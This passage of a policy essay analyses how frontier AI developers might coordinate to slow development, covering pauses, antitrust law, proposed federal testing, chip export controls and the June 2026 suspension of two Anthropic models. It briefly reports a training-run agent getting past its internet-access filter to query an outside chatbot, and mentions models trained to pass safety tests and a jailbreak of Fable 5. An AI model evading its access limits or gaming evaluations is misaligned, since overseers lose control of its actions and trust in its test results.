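Altman told reporters in July that pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios, and Amodei thinks coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work and let them keep their commercial advantage. If they are sincere, they are describing the second game, but a company that planned to cheat would say the same thing. Amodei also seems to expect that some developers won't cooperate, because he prefers regulation on the grounds that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily",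 in a passage that The American Conservative quotes.

The companies' actions are better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and removed a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change doesn't show whether Anthropic would slow down if its rivals did too, since even a company willing to do that has a reason not to slow down alone. But it does suggest that Anthropic takes the risk of slowing down alone seriously.

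Then came a run of pauses that nobody forced on the companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. It also slowed its broader development and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and press reports from September fill in most of the details:

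| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, reported 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
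| Anthropic, reported 30 November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot.

So a leading developer can stop for weeks without collapsing, which is a better result than the 0 in the table. But the companies were mostly repairing their own systems after failures, which they would have had reasons to do even without rivals. Each company also decided for itself when to start again. The longest of these delays with a stated length lasted weeks, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. The pauses are decent evidence that companies will accept short delays after a visible failure, but they provide little evidence about whether companies would accept a slowdown long enough to lose their lead.

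Amodei offers more evidence for the friendlier game. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can reward caution. But a practice that attracts recruits is usually much easier to adopt than a year's delay. He concedes that this method works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

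The two-player table doesn't account for some developers being ahead of others. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. The results depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubts about whether there is a prize at all. Both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other won't. In a fourth outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Avoiding that outcome requires the laggard to become more afraid of a catastrophe, which cutting its supply of chips doesn't achieve. A larger winner's advantage leaves less room for any agreement. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and a government or company that believes this is probably playing the first game.

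### What a state can add

Each kind of state backing changes a different part of the game.

| What the state adds | What it changes | What companies can do by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust clearance | Lets rivals agree on pace in the first place | Discuss safety, and slow down separately |
| Compulsory reporting and inspection | Raises the chance of detection, *d* | Invite evaluators in, and ask them to leave |
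| Penalties | Raises the cost of getting caught, *p* | Sign contracts with fines, or rely on bad publicity |
| Standing to bargain with other states | Brings in developers that domestic law can't reach | Talk to foreign companies |
| Protection against theft | Stops a racer from starting with a pacer's stolen work | Secure their own systems and warn each other |
| Money and compute | Raises the payoff for pacing | Spend their own |

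Inspection and penalties depend on each other. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the bank supervisors on whom Amodei models his embedded evaluators are effective only because serious government penalties back them. In the game, an evaluator with no regulator behind it raises the chance of detection (*d*) but leaves the penalty (*p*) close to zero, apart from embarrassment. That could be enough in the second game but useless in the first.

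A government can also reward pacing instead of punishing racing. Suppose it gives chips or contracts worth *b* to each developer that paces, and takes them back from any it catches racing. Pacing is then the better choice when *d* times *b* is more than 1, the same condition as for a fine. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mild version of this, in which federal agencies would refuse to use frontier systems that haven't gone through a recognised safety evaluation. That proposal rewards developers for submitting to tests, but a government could make the same reward conditional on pacing.

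A developer that slows down still needs protection against theft, because a rival that steals its model's files gets the benefit of racing without paying for the research. Companies can provide some of this protection themselves. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating to stop Chinese actors from copying their work. But a company can't match a government's access to classified intelligence, offer Beijing anything on export controls, or promise that other American companies will keep to a deal.

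### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Antitrust law is the most immediate reason companies have given for needing the government's help. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explain, courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, which means they don't ask whether the agreement did any good. Examples include price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to limit output. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms.

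A promise by rivals to improve their models more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output under antitrust law. If a court saw it that way, the companies' safety motives would probably not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction. Even under the rule of reason, courts look for benefits to competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe isn't obviously one. The companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but that would leave them without an agreement on pace.

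On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit in a California federal court against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when the other leaders publicly backed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) says they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. They still have to show that publicly backing an essay amounts to an agreement.

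The government could give the companies more certainty in three ways:

- The antitrust agencies could publish guidance on what they regard as lawful. They did this for cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to be a problem.
- The Justice Department could review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it.
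- Congress could pass a statute that exempts certain conduct from antitrust law. It would have to specify which companies may take part, what they may agree on and for how long, and probably who supervises them.

Only the statute would reliably protect the companies from private lawsuits like the one in California, because an agency's promise not to sue doesn't bind other plaintiffs. Existing exceptions don't go far enough. Holland & Knight say the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research, gives pacing agreements only partial protection. Guidelines from 2000 presumed many collaborations lawful if the participants together held no more than 20% of the market, and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asked the agencies to restore that presumption. But the presumption never covered agreements that are illegal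 *per se*, and the leading AI companies would almost certainly be over the 20% limit.

Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). But OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI had been doing for several weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* also quotes Altman saying that the work could begin without an exemption or legislation.

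Antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the division, said legitimate work on safety and security doesn't need an exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

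The officials are probably right about safety research and warnings about attacks, but Amodei is right that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement was about technical information and doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

A waiver would make a pacing agreement lawful but would not make anyone keep it, so in the first game both developers would sign and then race. In the second game it could be very useful, because the developers mostly need to hear from each other. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring every frontier developer to slow down, since the companies would then not need an agreement with each other. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would work this way. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also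 suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier scenario put international coordination first.

### Pausing by private agreement

The most detailed plan for doing without the state is three years old. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that developers should stop work only when a test gives them a reason to. Their scheme has five steps:

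1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
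5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

Tying the pause to a failed test makes the second game more likely. A general slowdown requires companies to give up progress because of a danger that some of them doubt, but with a failed test they would stop just after seeing evidence of it. Such pauses would also be rare, so companies would give up less by agreeing to them in advance. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

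Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with penalties. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models and tells all the developers to pause when a model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. Alaga and Schuett prefer the third version as a compromise between what would be desirable and what companies might accept. It may also reduce the antitrust risk, since developers would hear about a failure from the auditor and wouldn't have to talk to each other.

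They still think the law should eventually require pausing. A contract can't easily force a company to stop, because the company can pay the fine and continue. Public pressure could fade, or the profits from a very successful model could outweigh it. Developers might train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. A company in the lead could also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and with several auditors, a company that was behind might trigger one to catch up. The plan also leaves the hardest details open, including how dangerous a model has to be to fail and which other models count as similar.

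Lehane made a more modest case for private action in September, when he promised to build industry standards "with or without government support". He wanted to start with monitoring, so that developers notice when a model is working around its limits, and said that OpenAI was preparing a framework for reporting serious incidents of this kind. These standards can work without solving the first game, because a developer gains from knowing what its own models are doing whether or not its rivals do the same. Lehane said industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. Voluntary standards are a good way to begin before Congress acts, but Lehane, like Alaga and Schuett, would go beyond them.

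### A government that tests but can't block

OpenAI's federal blueprint, dated 2 June 2026, gives the government a role somewhere between convener and regulator. OpenAI writes that no single laboratory, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that democratic processes should. Its proposal for CAISI would work as follows:

1. Congress makes the office permanent and gives it money, technical staff and access to classified computing.
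2. Once it has the capacity, developers have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release.
3. CAISI tests each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends changes, without approving or blocking the release.
4. The developer decides what to do, and publishes the findings and its response.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, the developer can release the model without penalty.

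Outside assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically check models, including powerful ones used only inside a company, and measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

In the second game, these arrangements might be all that the companies need. Each company would know much more about what the others were doing, from a source with no product to sell. In the first game, the arrangements would fail. OpenAI does want enforceable consequences for companies that break the rules, but none of the rules limits speed, so a developer that disclosed everything could race and still comply fully.

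The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also found practical problems. CAISI can't block a release and loses its chance to test a model if it runs late, so the requirement's strength depends on how well the office can keep up, which is a real concern on its present budget. Many of the tests don't exist yet, including agreed ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, but the think tank warns that Congress could override the state laws before the federal system works.

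Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system closer to aircraft regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the mandatory tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could enforce a safety standard against a company that wanted to ignore it. Officials would also have much more power over which models people can use.

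### What the state might do with the power

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calls this sort of regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices known for their queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his objection that models would wait in line for approval while China carried on without the same constraints. The wait depends on staffing and deadlines, but the point about China is harder to answer because it is the first game again, with a developer that American penalties can't reach.

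The companies might also gain too much influence over the regulator. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that if AI is as consequential as its makers claim, "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write its rules while protected by an antitrust waiver. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries usually acquire their own regulation. Keeping the government out wouldn't solve this since, as Lehane says, the laboratories already largely set their own rules.

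State misuse is a separate danger, even if the regulator has no ties to industry. An official with the power to block dangerous models could use it against a company that has annoyed the president. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was justified, because it did not define the security concern. Amodei's June proposal tried to limit this risk by restricting the blocking power to the four areas of testing and adding safeguards against political favouritism, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). As Hot Air summarises it, his November version would also require the government to follow a defined administrative process before blocking anything.

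A government may also want to race. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the July letter, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. If he is right, officials might not use their power to punish racing, or might use it only on companies they dislike. A fixed rule such as a 90-day wait gives them less discretion because it applies to every company. But it also delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and to treat them differently, officials would have to judge which are dangerous.

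## Why the United States, and who objects?

A waiting period passed by Congress would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Any wider arrangement needs a government to bring in developers elsewhere, and the industry's proposals mostly give that job to the US government. The argument for US leadership starts with how much of the industry the United States already controls. The sharpest objections concern how it used that control in June 2026.

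### What the United States controls

Four of the six top-tier developers in March were American, and computing power is even more concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, with China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. It also cites Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues large computing clusters, which counted the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 combined. Such counts miss undisclosed clusters. Forecasts for 2025 put spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion by American companies and nearly $100 billion in China.

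American companies such as Nvidia also design most of the chips used for frontier AI, but depend on allies to make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Through the foreign direct product rule, the US government applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule for advanced chips still covers destinations worldwide.

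Older networks also give the United States influence. It has military alliances with most of the rich democracies and shares intelligence with several of them, which would help in checking whether a country was keeping an agreement. Banks worldwide need dollars, so American financial sanctions affect companies that never trade with America. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". A country that hosts a network's hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off.

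This is strong evidence that no agreement on frontier AI can work without the United States. It is weaker evidence that the United States should lead one, since a country with three quarters of the compute could also join a body that someone else chairs. The case for US leadership also depends on the claim that Washington can act quickly and enforce an agreement, because it can change what most of the leading companies do with a single law and can offer or withhold chips without waiting for other countries to vote.

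### Chips as leverage

Export controls work by requiring a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists the chips it controls and the destinations and uses that require one. It can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it on conditions the buyer must accept to get the chips.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its conditions capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped for use in the United States, and required the final customer to screen out unauthorised remote users. A government could add a safety condition in the same way, such as requiring buyers to report their largest training runs.

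By November, policy was moving in the other direction. Chinese companies had been renting chips in foreign data centres that they could not legally import, and BIS (2026) announced a rule against it, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Sellers already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November and added several controls:

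- A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre later starts serving such customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
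- Sellers need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers that meet reporting requirements.
- Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure. That is about 0.3% of the number of chips Epoch counted in China. Splitting a large cluster across several sites doesn't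 avoid the limit if the sites are linked, and unlinked sites are much less useful for a single training run.

It's hard to say how much leverage this gives Washington over China. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If that is right, the earlier controls left a large gap, and closing it would hurt China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting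 Nvidia chips to China.

Enforcement has been patchy too. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

Once the chip controls are well enforced, Washington's leverage over Beijing will consist mostly of an offer to relax them, because it can't threaten to take away chips that China already can't get. That offer is valuable only if Chinese developers still need American chips when Washington makes it, and each tightening of the controls gives China another reason to make its own.

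The controls also affect friendly countries. Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates were among the nine countries that joined Washington's declaration on AI supply chains in November. That month's chip rule listed Singapore as a place with a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for chips going to the Emirates, except in dealings between preapproved entities, and that Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers in many allied countries. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

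Allies also have trouble predicting US policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It eased sales to China the following January, then tightened the controls in November, when it formally rescinded the Biden rule. A country deciding whether to build its AI industry under American leadership has to guess what the terms will be in two years.

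### Democracies first, or China from the start?

Amodei made an early version of the case for starting with democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In what he called an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support. Eventually its adversaries would be so isolated that they would rather accept the same bargain than keep competing.

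Starting with a small group is practical because its members can agree sooner, already have treaties, and are used to sharing secrets. Democracies also have courts, newspapers and opposition parties, which make it harder for a government to break a promise quietly. Countries that join later would know what they were getting, because the benefits would already exist.

Amodei's 2024 strategy was largely a plan for winning the AI race, but by 2026 he wanted to slow it down. A coalition that leaves China out can't delay its own progress by more than its lead without falling behind. Suppose its best developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep their present speed. If the coalition stops completely, China catches up in six months. If it continues at half speed, China catches up in a year, but the coalition has still delayed its own models by only six months. Amodei hopes to gain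 a year or two, so he needs either a much longer lead or China's agreement.

Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. Abecassis and colleagues say in one passage that open models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, lag by three months on certain capabilities, and in another that they lag by more than six months. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because developers who learn partly by copying the leader would slow down when the leader did. Chip controls could also lengthen the lead. But the calculation would have to be far off for the lead to be two years instead of six months.

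The case for including China from the start is therefore strongest for limits on the speed of AI development. A government that helped to write a limit has more reason to keep it than one that was handed it afterwards, and a country that expects to be isolated has a reason to race while it still can. Including China would slow the negotiation and probably weaken the terms. It would also mean sharing some information that democracies would be reluctant to share, such as a detailed report of how a model broke into a network, which could help an attacker. Allies can begin common tests and joint work on defences without China and lose little, but a slowdown of a year or two would probably lose much of its value if China were left out.

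### The June suspension

How the United States treats its friends became a practical question in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened, though as one party's version:

- **9 June.** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defending computer systems.
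- **12 June.** The Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic shut both models down that evening.
- **26 June.** The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June.** The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

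News reports gave different accounts of who lost access. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) emphasised foreigners, while Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disabled all access. The order covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company cut off all users of the two models, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

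National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells an individual company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that such letters don't necessarily get the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. This one had no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules.

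The legal basis was also unclear. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that export law traditionally regulates things that move from one country to another, but a model like Fable 5 stays on servers while people elsewhere send it questions. American law treats giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", but it is disputed whether answering a foreigner's question counts as one. In November the government removed the standing export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

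### Was the danger real?

Anthropic says the Amazon technique got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When it tested other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. If these results are right, cutting off foreigners denied them very little. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. It also says CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

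The government has offered less public evidence for its case. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5. Kessler said that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI does such assessments. However, the government has not published an assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's tests.

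Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes the underlying disagreement. Anthropic argued about incremental risk, or how much danger a model adds to what is already available. A capability-based view holds that a dangerous ability is worth controlling wherever it appears. That view is somewhat persuasive when the weaker alternatives are slower or less reliable, but Anthropic's results make it hard to apply here because the government left the other models alone.

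In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated its earlier view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order didn't come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". To settle the matter, it offered the government earlier access to its models, computing power for research and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied lifting the controls to promises by Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks. S&P Global reported that Kessler warned in July that BIS could restrict the spread of a developer's models if the developer ignored the voluntary testing arrangements in the president's June executive order. The threat of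 restrictions makes those arrangements much less voluntary.

### Why Europeans and Canadians saw a "kill switch"

For people in Paris or Toronto, the form of the order mattered more than the details of the jailbreak, because the order treated allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. American export rules normally let most goods go to Canada without a licence, but this order covered Canadians as foreign nationals. When the government began to relax the controls, it started with American organisations.

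No foreign user had broken a rule before the June order, which gave foreign hospitals and banks no requirements to meet and no one to appeal to. Under Altman's proposed forum, countries would get the technology if they followed agreed standards, so members could at least protect their access by complying.

Some Canadians and Europeans had predicted something like this. Abecassis and colleagues include researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and at universities and think tanks across Europe. Seven months before the order, they warned that a country with frontier AI could threaten to give other countries worse service or cut them off completely. They thought the danger was greatest for public services, because citizens can't switch to another tax office the way a company can switch suppliers if the existing one depends on a foreign model.

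"Kill switch" is slightly misleading, since Washington could not shut the models off itself and needed a company that would obey. The outage was also short and affected two models out of many. But customers abroad can't predict which model will be cut off next, or for how long.

The episode is also evidence for a kind of American leadership. Within hours, one government changed what people everywhere could use, which no international body could have done. American developers would comply with a US-led system because American law binds them, and foreign customers would mostly comply because they need the chips and the models. Foreigners have no comparable way to make the US government comply. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, and nobody else can vote its government out. This is the legitimacy objection, and it would apply even if every American decision were technically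 correct. An American promise of steady access would be more credible if the government published its criteria, gave notice and reasons for its decisions, and let foreign governments appeal them.

### The bridge powers' alternative

Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers" build their own frontier AI together. These are countries that have talent, data and computing resources, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They now have to choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind without them. Separate national projects would be expensive and would duplicate each other, so the proposed partnership would have a few central research sites, shared funding and guaranteed access to the resulting models. Abecassis and colleagues claim that it could produce frontier models.

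Its argument about cost is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so several countries can divide a bill that none of them would want to pay alone. The authors project these costs by extending past trends:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

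The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, roughly the price of one leading cluster in 2028. Its plans include five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Half a million chips would be more than six times the 79,000 that Epoch counted in the G7 outside the United States. That would also be nearly half the American total in 2025, but the American total will have grown by 2027.

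The table gives figures per run and per cluster, but a serious developer needs several runs and many failed experiments. The blueprint warns that its projections have significant limitations, and it cites Amodei's expectation that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times its own figure. It aims to spend less by concentrating on new methods and reliability instead of matching American scale. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have produced good models cheaply, but the blueprint acknowledges that those models performed below the frontier.

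The evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone who was born in Canada or France but has worked in California for 20 years. The partnership would have to persuade many of them to move, probably while competing with very large American salaries.

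The project's most awkward weakness is its dependence on American hardware, which appears in the endnotes. According to one, enough computing power means, in practice, American-produced chips, and according to another, the plans for European computing assume continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies. A project meant to escape American control would therefore need American export licences whenever Washington chose to require them, and the November rule includes a way to add more countries.

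Still, depending on chips is safer than depending on a model on someone else's servers. An order like the one in June stops a model the same evening, while a ban on new chips leaves the installed ones running, so the partnership would have months or years to respond. The blueprint is more convincing as insurance against an American cut-off than as a plan to match OpenAI, because even a model somewhat behind the frontier could keep a tax office open.

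Member governments would have a good reason to follow the partnership's rules, because they would own the models and could lose access by leaving. Nobody outside the partnership would have to follow them. The partnership would also add another developer to the race. With six developers, each needs about 87% confidence in every other one for an even chance that all the others will pace. With seven, it needs about 89%. That is a small increase, and the bridge powers would gain frontier development of their own, which they could offer to slow down.

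### The United Nations and China's objection

A body centred on the United Nations would best answer the legitimacy objection, because almost every country is a member and each has one vote in the General Assembly. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but either the United States or China can veto them. Countries without frontier developers could easily accept a UN limit on frontier AI, since they would give up little. American and Chinese companies would follow it if their own governments made it law.

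A UN process could still be useful, because governments outside the two leading countries buy models, host data centres and control markets that developers want to enter. If enough of them refused to buy models that had not passed an agreed test, companies would have a commercial reason to submit their models for testing. But many countries would have to turn down useful technology together, which is itself hard to coordinate.

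China's complaint about closed and exclusive groupings appeals to the same principle of equal membership. The complaint also serves China's interests, because China has promoted its own world AI body and would lose influence if Washington's allies wrote the rules. But China is right that a coalition has no authority over countries outside it. Chinese developers answer to Beijing, and Beijing has no obvious reason to enforce limits written by a coalition that is also restricting its access to chips. It would have a reason if it feared an uncontrolled AI more than losing the race, or if Washington offered enough in return. A body led by Beijing would have the same problem with Anthropic and OpenAI, which would need Washington's permission before they could safely promise it anything about their models.

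## Which older international bodies could serve as models?

Governments have faced similar problems with atomic energy, air travel, banking and satellites, and the United States took a leading part in most of the resulting bodies. SiliconANGLE reported that Altman's models for his forum also included international financial standards. Other possible models are a Cold War export-control group, a satellite company and a physics laboratory. Few of these bodies could force a state to do anything, and states complied mostly because someone controlled something they wanted.

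### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and four colleagues had written that spring. The group thought inspection alone would not work, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The plants would be spread across countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the authority collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on uranium or plutonium "denatured" to make it useless for bombs, which the group wrongly believed was possible.

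President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. The report had deliberately left out punishment to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the bomb first, discuss controls afterwards and keep the veto. On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet support, the plan had failed by early 1947.

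A large part of the problem was that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium reserves and the secrecy of their research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. China could make the same objection to any AI agreement that asked it to declare its data centres before the United States accepted a limit.

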